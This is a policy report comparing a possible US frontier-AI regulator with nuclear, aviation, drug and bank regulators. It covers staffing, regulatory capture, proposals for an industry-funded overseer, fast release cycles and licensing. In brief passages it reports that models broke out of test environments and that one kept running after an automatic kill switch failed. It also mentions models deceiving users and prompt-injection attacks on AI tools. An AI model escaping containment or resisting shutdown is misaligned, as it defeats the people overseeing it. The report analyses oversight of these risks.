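Help with biological weapons arguably meets the first two conditions, because a rule that applies only after someone misuses the model may come too late. Biased hiring does not seem to meet them, because employment law already applies to the employer.

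A narrow remit gives examiners something definite to look for. For example, they can measure how much further a novice gets towards making a pathogen with the model than with a search engine. But even within one hazard, a user of a general-purpose model can ask for the same help in thousands of ways, split the request into harmless-looking parts, or give the model new tools. If the examiners find nothing, they learn much less about the methods they didn't try than about those they did.

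Chemical regulators have long dealt with products that have many uses. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law of 2006, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year must assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company must set out safe conditions for each use it has identified. A customer with a different use generally has to either ask the supplier to add it or assess the risk itself. Uses can be added later, so nobody has to predict them all at the start.

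Regulating a hazard found in many products can be slow, as asbestos shows. Builders and manufacturers put it in roofing, pipes and brake pads, and its fibres damaged people's lungs in much the same way whatever the product. The EPA banned most uses in the United States in 1989, after ten years of work. Two years later a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it chose the least burdensome option. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the one type still in use. This was 35 years after the first ban, even though regulators had legal power over asbestos and good evidence of its harm.

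Asbestos was also easier to assess than a frontier model, because its fibres do not become more dangerous when a customer finds a new use for them. A customer can make a model more capable by connecting it to other software, so an assessment of the model alone may soon be out of date.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base the rules on the company. They think it is difficult to define what rules based on models or uses should cover.

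SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and legislators later added a minimum cost of $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from late 2024 that could beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. It did well partly because it used more computing power to think about each question, which a training threshold does not count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also uses training compute as its example of a proxy that can go wrong.

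Their example of a use-based law is a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required paperwork for AI systems that could materially affect decisions about jobs, loans and other services. They argue that, as worded, the bill might have required a business to do an impact assessment because it had advertised a job on social media. They add that users can do little about some of the worst dangers, such as a model that deceives them, because those dangers arise in training.

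Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any company spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Its duties could apply to everything risky the company does, including how it guards algorithmic secrets, screens its staff and uses unreleased models internally. A company might have to report regularly whether it had found dangerous new behaviour in any of its systems, so nobody would need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour at least some duty to disclose but take no position on stricter options, which range up to the constant inspection nuclear plants face.

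It makes sense to approve each medicine as a product, because a company's later actions rarely make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. But a widely used AI system can become riskier overnight if the company's security fails.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few developers. A fixed sum can also go out of date, and the Institute for Law & AI (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that exact numerical thresholds are especially likely to. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to revise theirs less often, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

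Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with developers below the limit. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for the largest companies would miss many sources of that help. They say they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules.

A rule that covers everything a company does needs some other limit, such as a short list of hazards. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) criticizes treating AI as a single object when it has many layers, because any risk can then justify sweeping oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that lawmakers who want to discourage the misuse of a dangerous ability could instead choose which developers to cover by testing their models for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of such triggers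 because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for the danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal solves the problem of whom to regulate when a product has no fixed use. But it gives regulators no standard for how safe is safe enough, and they acknowledge that measuring dangerous abilities would be just as hard under their scheme.

### What generality changes

A fair count of AI oversight capacity should include agencies other than CAISI. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI, and bank regulators examine automated lending, but the 65-to-1 ratio between the NRC's and CAISI's budgets leaves out their work. The ratio is more informative about hazards that no other agency covers. Even for those hazards, AI's generality probably raises the number of staff an office needs, because an expert on pathogens cannot easily stand in for an expert on cyberattacks. The NRC's total does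 not show how many of each would be enough.

The objection is a bigger problem for plans that copy an institutional design. An AI agency could not approve a frontier model for one declared use, as the FDA approves a medicine, because the label would not restrict what the model can do. The agency could still limit operating conditions, as the FAA does, at least for models that run on developers' servers. It could also test for particular hazards or place duties on the company.

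The history of electricity suggests that rules for a general-purpose technology develop piecemeal, with insurers, cities and professional bodies acting before any national agency. Nuclear power developed under a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, so a forecast for AI based only on the NRC's history could miss much of what happens. But chemicals also had many uses, and in 1976 Congress gave the EPA broad authority over them in one law.

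## Few developers, and the comparison with bank supervisors

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than most hazardous industries, which affects how many people a regulator needs. Only three to six American companies develop frontier AI, depending on the list. Every list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the longer ones add Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. By comparison, hundreds of companies sell prescription medicines in the United States, and the country has 54 nuclear power plants. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large airliners, but the FAA also oversees the airlines that fly them and the workshops that repair them.

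The NRC has 2,802 staff, or about 52 for each nuclear plant. At that ratio, overseeing three to six AI developers would take 156 to 312 people. This estimate is crude because the NRC also regulates hospitals, fuel plants and waste. But it suggests that an AI office could match the NRC's staffing per plant with about a tenth as many people.

### Fewer inspectors, stronger companies

Having few developers to supervise reduces only part of an AI office's work. Reading safety reports and interviewing employees take about twice as long for two companies as for one. But designing a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes the same effort however many companies' models the office will use it on.

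Having only a few companies, all of them rich, also makes each one harder to oversee. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that rate, CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for fifteen engineers and leave nothing for computing power. The companies also know far more about their products than any outsider does, which can defeat even a mature regulator. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes.

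Penalties are also harder to use when there are so few developers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the market. Shutting down one of three frontier developers would remove a large part of the industry.

The US government has shown that it can temporarily stop a developer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg. Anthropic called the move excessive, and according to Thomas, officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. But the government imposed them using the Commerce Department's power over exports, not through CAISI.

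### Chinese and open-weight developers

The count of three to six leaves out every developer outside the United States. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Eastland and Cook describe as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it.

Thomas would regulate such models through the companies that offer them to Americans. Cloud hosts and resellers could not provide a foreign closed model until an overseer had certified the American version. A registry would list the open-weight models cleared for use, and anyone deploying one would have to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined user could evade the rules, and expects them to work mainly on businesses. His scheme would also mean policing far more companies, since thousands of businesses might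 deploy an open-weight model.

How much foreign developers matter depends on the hazard. A dangerous release abroad weakens American safeguards against misuse, but it has little effect on dangers inside an American company, such as the theft of an unreleased model or a system that escapes during testing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September that models had broken out of test environments. In one incident that month, an automatic kill switch failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it. Only a few companies can have such accidents with the most capable American models, and all are subject to American law.

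### How bank supervision works

Banking also has a few very large companies that are hard to understand from outside and can do enormous damage. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, gave its most intensive supervision to only eight of them. It assigned each one a team of 15 to 20 staff who worked on no other bank.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. He defines supervision as strong powers to gather information, combined with discretion over how to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at every level and evaluate new products before launch, without first opening an investigation. If something worries them, they can advise the bank privately, then require changes, and then penalise the bank if it resists. Wills would bar AI companies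 from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. The supervisors could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Bank supervisors spend most of their time reading reports, some of which arrive every day. They hold regular meetings with the bank's managers and directors. They mainly judge whether the bank has sound methods for finding and controlling its own risks, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks doubtful. An AI team could likewise begin with a developer's own safety evaluations and repeat any that gave a surprising result. It would need logs of what the models did and access to versions without safeguards. The team might be able to work from its own offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do, but examining a model's weights on the developer's premises would be safer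 than sending a copy to the government.

The NRC also watches its companies continuously, through resident inspectors at nuclear plants. But banks are probably the closer match for AI developers, because the risks at both change quickly. A bank can take on a dangerous position in days, whereas a reactor keeps much the same design for decades. The evidence of a bank's risks is also mostly in documents and computer systems. AI developers change their models constantly, and some of the worst dangers may arise while they use a new model internally, before any release that would prompt an inspection.

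This kind of oversight is expensive and gives officials a lot of power. In his 2025 paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow it only under three conditions:

- no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal
- the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion
- supervision could actually achieve it.

The case for the first condition is that fixed rules work badly when companies can learn to satisfy them on paper, when outsiders struggle to understand the business, and when safety can deteriorate between inspections. The second condition depends on how much harm an accident could do. Giving each company its own supervisory team costs less when there are few companies.

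The third condition is the most doubtful for AI. Bank supervisors have accepted measures, such as how much of its own money a bank has to absorb losses, and unusual leverage. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta describe supervision as a way for governments and banks to manage financial risk together, though the government cannot give up control of the risk that remains. The American government insures deposits and lends to banks in a panic, and a bank that lost its deposit insurance could hardly stay in business. AI developers don't depend on the government in this way, so their supervisors would need strong legal powers from the start.

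### How many supervisors AI would need

If AI developers had supervisory teams the size of the Federal Reserve's in 2014, three developers with 15 supervisors each would need 45 people, and six with 20 each would need 120. If every supervisor earned the $1 million that Thomas gives for an engineer, salaries would total $45 million to $120 million a year, or three to eight times CAISI's 2026 budget. Many supervisors would not be engineers, however, and would earn less.

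These are only the people who would watch particular companies. An AI office would also need researchers to develop tests, engineers to run them, security staff to protect the companies' secrets, and lawyers for disputes. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each plant, they make up about 4 percent of its staff. Many of the rest work on other areas, such as hospitals and waste, but many do the research, engineering and legal work that the residents rely on. The Federal Reserve also had help from a separate regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which kept its own examiners at many large banks.

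Other differences could lower the number. JPMorgan Chase had about 240,000 employees in 2014, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic has now, and a smaller company may need a smaller supervisory team.

Even a corrected figure would show only what the Federal Reserve did in 2014, not what is adequate for banks, let alone for AI. But the calculation does show that dedicated teams for every American frontier developer would require dozens of people rather than thousands, so cost is a weak objection to them.

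### Capture

Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to put its interests before the public's, which is known as regulatory capture. The cause can be money, as when an examiner hopes for a well-paid job at the bank, or familiarity, since people who meet every week tend to pick up each other's assumptions. Supervision is especially vulnerable because much of it is discretionary and confidential, which makes leniency hard for outsiders to detect.

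Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, is the largest American bank ever to fail. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the bank's main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there over five years but never forced it to fix its lending. The office had also obstructed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which was supposed to provide a second check. Washington Mutual was the office's largest fee payer and supplied over a tenth of its revenue. Congress abolished the office after the crisis.

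Relying on fees would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator because there are so few developers. If six developers shared the regulator's cost equally, each would supply a sixth of its income.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is weaker evidence of capture. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had not seen how serious the problems were, and had been slow to make the bank fix the ones they did see. The review partly blamed a 2018 law that led to looser rules for banks of that size, and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive. Supervisors can fail without being captured by the banks if their superiors discourage them from acting. An AI supervisor under an administration that dislikes regulation would face the same pressure.

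Bank and nuclear regulators have several safeguards against capture. They can move supervisors to a different company at least every five years, and make them wait before taking a job with a company they oversaw. They can examine the same issue at several companies at once, which makes a lenient team easier to spot. A second agency can check the first, although at Washington Mutual the first agency obstructed the second. Long waiting periods would be a problem in AI, because the supervised companies are also the main employers of people with the right skills. An engineer might not join the government if it meant years out of the field afterwards.

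### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, in which the industry would pay for an overseer outside the government. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* takes as its model FINRA, which is funded by its members and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Hassabis's body would set benchmarks to determine which models count as frontier models, and could include foreign and open-weight ones. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it to be operating "before year-end",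 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Three days later, Eastland and Cook reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The new regulator would report to the SEC, but it was unclear what tests it would use, who would fund it and what the SEC's role would be.

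Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA-style body in April, argues that it could write rules faster than a government agency and pay engineers what they earn in industry. He also thinks it would be more independent, because the president could not dismiss a private board but can dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* that June. Thomas admits that Congress could give a public agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but points out that it never has.

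Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred something closer to a hazardous-industry regulator. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) describes his proposal as an FAA for AI, a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release.

The main criticism of the FINRA model concerns industry funding. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The article also warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become a prime target for spies, and that without a guaranteed right of access it could test only what the companies chose to show it. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman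 of the Federal Trade Commission, said this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies from competition.

FINRA's defenders can point to its board, where 12 public governors outnumber 10 from the industry. But the industry governors are drawn from thousands of firms with different interests, while in AI two or three companies could control the industry's side. Thomas would have developers elect their governors instead of giving each company a seat, and would require independent governors to outnumber them. If the body failed to write a rule its government supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write one itself.

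Thomas would also collect the money from companies that provide computing power, to reduce the influence of any one developer. This would work better for Anthropic than for Google, which is both a developer and a major seller of computing power. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a more direct safeguard, in which the government would examine developers itself and assign some of their auditors, so that developers have less chance of choosing lenient ones.

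### What became of the plan

No FINRA-style regulator for AI appears to have been in place by early December 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in mid-September it was working with the other two companies on such a body. Two weeks later President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

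Bessent's public position had changed by then. In an interview published on 3 October, he called on the industry to police itself, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. The White House had given a task force under Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC, 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton could still let the industry set up a self-regulatory body. Compulsory membership would need a law, however, and senators left for their pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports.

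At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Bank supervisors work for the public and can demand information and changes, whereas under the accord the companies hire the auditors and their own boards decide what to do about the findings.

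## Rapid release cycles

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models in the six weeks to 18 November 2026, while companies were still arranging the audits they had promised under the accord. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, puts the four companies' total for the year at 44, or about one a week. An agency that spends years reviewing a reactor or an airliner seems a poor guide to overseeing an industry that releases models this often.

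That objection combines three problems. A review may take longer than the gap between releases, a model may change after a regulator has approved it, and some of the danger may arise inside the company before it releases the model. Faster reviews would solve only the first problem.

### Review times

The NRC now aims to finish its safety evaluation of a new reactor design, construction permit or licence within 18 months, and of most changes to an existing licence within 12. These periods begin once staff have accepted the application for review and end before the final decision. The NRC adopted these schedules on 23 May 2025, the day President Trump ordered it to reform. His order calls for stricter, fixed deadlines that run from the first required step to the final decision. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025),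 they are 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for keeping an existing one running. The NRC has left these deadlines to a future rule.

Airliners take much longer. Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003, and the FAA granted it in August 2011. Boeing spent most of those eight years designing, building and test-flying the aircraft while FAA engineers followed the work. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months, or six if a drug could significantly improve on existing treatments. That period starts 60 days after the company applies, and the company has usually spent years on clinical trials by then.

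These figures measure different things. The nearest AI equivalent of the FDA's ten months is the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

### How quickly models replace one another

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single index of AI capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

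Leads have not kept getting shorter, though. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead on 9 June, and no model released by mid-August had passed it. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the top two models after November's releases were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

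Some of these changes in the lead may be noise, because Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5 in one edition of the index and 0.8 points behind in another. The overall rise is much clearer, with the top score growing by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Companies also withdraw models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and plans to shut off developers' access to it on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Developers would then have had access to GPT-5 for 16 months, which is less than the 18 months the NRC allows for evaluating a reactor.

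### A ten-month review of a 2026 model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which topped Epoch AI's index with a score of 156, on 5 February 2026. If a review on the FDA's ten-month schedule had started that day, it would have ended on 5 December. By then OpenAI had released five successors, not counting cheaper versions: GPT-5.4 in March, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A six-month review would have ended after three successors. Even the 30 days that Hassabis proposed would have ended two days after GPT-5.4 came out.

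At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 12 points in ten months. When Epoch AI launched its index, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. If that still holds, the newest models at the end of the review could handle tasks about five times as long as the reviewed model could. Test scores may exaggerate the practical difference. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

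The five successors do not show that a ten-month review would be useless. If the law required approval before release, the successors would have had to wait too. If there were enough examiners to review several models at once, new models would still have come out just as often, each about ten months late. The FDA already reviews drugs this way. It approved 50 new drugs in 2024, slightly more than the 44 models of 2026, even though each review took months.

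A long compulsory review delays the benefits of good models, but it does not let dangerous ones through. Voluntary testing, such as CAISI's, can let them through because a company can release its model before the testers finish, so their findings may come too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Changes after approval

A company can turn a model into a different product without training a new one. TecAdmin describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. But Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. A regulator that approved Fable would know little about the risks of Mythos. Google's Gemini 4 Neon can direct several copies of a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so tests of each model alone could miss what they can do together.

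Customers can also change a model by giving it new tools, writing new standing instructions for it, or fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). A developer can record these changes and report the important ones to a regulator if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if the model is open-weight.

Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that testing before release happens at one moment, while new users and attacks keep arriving after release. They cite a security company's finding that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. They recommend continued monitoring, and point out that regulators of aircraft and medicines already require it. But they report that only 9 percent of AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for such monitoring.

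### Danger before release

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. For almost four months, the company had a version of a model that would top Epoch AI's index on release.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing does not prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that a thief with a stolen copy could have found many serious vulnerabilities.

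A review at release comes too late to prevent such a theft, or an escape during testing like those developers confirmed in September. A longer review might even increase the danger, because the company would keep its most capable model in-house for longer and could use it to build the next one.

The older regulators step in before a product is ready for sale. A drug company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. A manufacturer needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, and an electricity company needs the NRC's permission to build a reactor. An AI office could similarly require a developer to notify it before giving a new model access to the developer's internal systems, or keep supervisors in continuous contact with the company.

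However, early checks need early evidence. The FDA reviews animal studies before the first human trial. An AI office might have tests of a smaller or half-trained version of the model, but these could miss abilities that appear later.

### How older regulators handle change

Mature regulators approve some products that change every year. Each February, experts convened by the World Health Organization recommend influenza strains for the next northern winter. The FDA then selects the strains for American vaccines, and manufacturers begin shipping doses in the summer. The FDA treats each new version as a change to an existing licence and does not require a new trial to show that it prevents flu.

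This works because manufacturers use the same process each year and the FDA has decades of evidence about its safety. The vaccine's effectiveness is less certain. In the winter of 2014–15, when the strains were a poor match, it reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by only about 19 percent. Regulators can accept that uncertainty because a poorly matched vaccine is still safe. An AI developer can also reuse its training methods, but this gives much weaker assurance that the next model will be safe, because developers usually train a new model to give it new abilities.

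The FDA can approve changes to medical devices that contain AI in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they might create. For example, the maker of software that detects tumours could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the retrained version still found enough of the tumours in a set of images that doctors had labelled, the maker could release it without another application.

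Approving updates in advance depends on a narrow use, an agreed test and a list of changes that the company can write beforehand. Frontier AI often lacks all three. A developer might get advance approval for updates that leave a model's score on a test of biological weapons knowledge below a fixed limit. If the test is good, that would help with the hazard it covers, but not with an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

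Nuclear plants have the most freedom. Under an NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can change its equipment or procedures without prior approval if the change passes eight tests and does not alter certain limits in its licence. For example, the change must not make a new type of accident possible, or more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident the plant has already analysed. The plant keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

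This freedom can lead to failures. Southern California Edison relied largely on the rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of operation. Investigators found that unexpected vibration had worn down many of the tubes, and the company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors had missed a chance to spot weaknesses in the company's evaluation.

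The rule also needs a detailed account of the plant and its possible accidents that engineers can check each change against. Frontier developers have no equally complete account of how their models could cause harm. They could still use a simpler version of the rule for small changes, such as giving a model a new tool, and go back to the regulator if tests showed an increase in a dangerous ability.

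Mature regulators find it harder to deal with a new kind of product. The NRC wrote its main licensing rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to seek exemptions. In January 2019 a law required the agency to create a licensing route for any type of reactor. The NRC published the final rule in March 2026, which it notes was almost two years before the legal deadline. American Action Forum, a think tank, calls the rule the agency's first comprehensive regulatory overhaul since 1989. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said that its regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies".

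The NRC is now moving much faster. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026) reports that the agency had 33 rules in progress in May, compared with the usual three to six a year. It planned to finish them in about two years instead of the normal five to seven, though some may miss the president's 18-month target. The NRC also says it completed recent reactor reviews ahead of schedule. A mature regulator can speed up when a president insists, but it is too early to know whether its decisions will be as good.

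### Is the pace a choice?

Developers release models quickly in part because no law requires them to wait, and regulation could change that. After Congress began in 1962 to require proof that new drugs work, the number reaching the American market each year fell by more than half, although economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. The US government delayed some AI releases in 2026, and developers sometimes delay their own. Google, for example, let cyber defenders try Gemini 4 Carbon in late October before releasing it generally on 10 November.

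The usual answer is that a developer who waits will fall too far behind its competitors. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, remarked that both companies announced more powerful models on 22 September despite talk of slowing down. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that month that the leader had changed again on a rival index. Prices fall quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, matched September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

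A rule for every American developer would remove much of this pressure, because none of them could gain by skipping the review, but foreign competition would remain. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 157 on Epoch AI's index in July, about the same as GPT-5.3 Codex had scored five months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for such tests, so the true gap may be larger. If the gap was about five months, a ten-month delay would have more than erased the American lead, while a one-month delay would have left most of it. Foreign competition is therefore a good argument against long reviews but a much weaker one against short ones.

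### Staffing, design and forecasts

Fast releases worsen the staff shortage at an AI office, and the effect grows with the length of each review. If teams of ten spent four weeks testing each of 44 models a year, the office would need about 38 full-time testers. If each review took ten months, it would need more than 400. In both cases, the office would have to hire the testers and develop the tests before the models arrived.

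An AI regulator should not copy the older agencies' timetables, but their early checks and rules for small changes look more useful. Deciding which changes are small is difficult. An overall capability score is not enough, because it can miss differences in particular skills. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Similarly, a new model's overall score could rise only slightly while a dangerous skill improves a lot.

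The pace of releases matters to a forecast of how oversight will grow mainly because it affects how long rules will last. The NRC took seven years to write its rule for new types of reactor. If each leading AI model kept its lead for seven weeks, the lead would change about fifty times in that period. Rules that depend on the technical details of today's models could be out of date before they took effect.

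## The absence of licensing

A slow review matters only if the company has to wait for it. The NRC, the FAA and the FDA can make companies wait because each runs a licensing regime, in which a company may not act or sell until the agency permits it. No American law makes a frontier developer wait for government approval before releasing a model. A critic could say this alone ruins the comparison, since an agency that issues no licenses does not need the staff or procedures of one that does.

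But people use "licensing" loosely, and governments already apply several milder requirements to frontier AI. In June 2026 the US government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Congress had never passed an AI licensing law.

### Kinds of legal permission

| Requirement | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government who it is and what it does | Drug factories register with the FDA every year |
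| Notification | Describe a particular step in advance, and sometimes wait for a fixed period | A supplement maker notifies the FDA at least 75 days before selling a new dietary ingredient |
| Mandatory audit | Let an independent examiner check its work | Companies on American stock exchanges have outside accountants audit their annual accounts |
| Product approval | Show that a product meets a standard before selling it | A drug company shows the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective |
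| Operator licence | Show that it is fit to carry on an activity | An airline needs an FAA certificate to carry passengers |

Dangerous industries often need both product approval and operator licences. The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and separately certifies the airline that flies it, because a well-designed aircraft is still dangerous if the airline skips maintenance.

The requirements also differ in who has to supply the evidence. A drug company can't sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe. A company that only has to register or notify can usually go ahead unless the government can show a reason to stop it.

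### What approval requires

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean product approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would take. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a company to run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step.

The tests and the veto reinforce each other. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because it can refuse approval to a company whose trials are poor. Companies also test more than they otherwise would, since the regulator's standard is usually higher than their own. And because a drug company makes much of its profit from its newest products, it will soon need another approval and has good reason to keep the regulator's trust. That incentive would probably be even stronger for a frontier developer, which would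 need approval for another model within months.

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let licensing work for medicines. The regulator can identify the product and the company behind it. It has tests that measure the risk, it can see whether the company ran them, and it can usually detect anyone who sells a drug without permission. The number of companies is manageable. The FDA also gets a lot of help from doctors, who control prescriptions, and from insurers, who decide which treatments to pay for.

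Frontier AI meets some of these conditions poorly. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but users modify a model in so many ways that an incident with one version may reveal little about the others. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could steal and use a model that failed its tests. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a developer should need approval earlier, for example before a large training run.

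Carpenter and Ezell consider testing perhaps the most serious obstacle. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have standard ways of measuring the damage. AI testers have no equally well-established signs of catastrophic risk. They often rely on red-teaming, in which people attack or misuse a model to expose its weaknesses, but people tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

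Enforcement is the other main obstacle. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise in return for approval. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. An AI developer might conceal a new model or move to a country with weaker rules. But training a frontier model takes a huge amount of computing power, which its suppliers could report. Competition between countries also does not always weaken standards. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but Europe moved towards the American approach.

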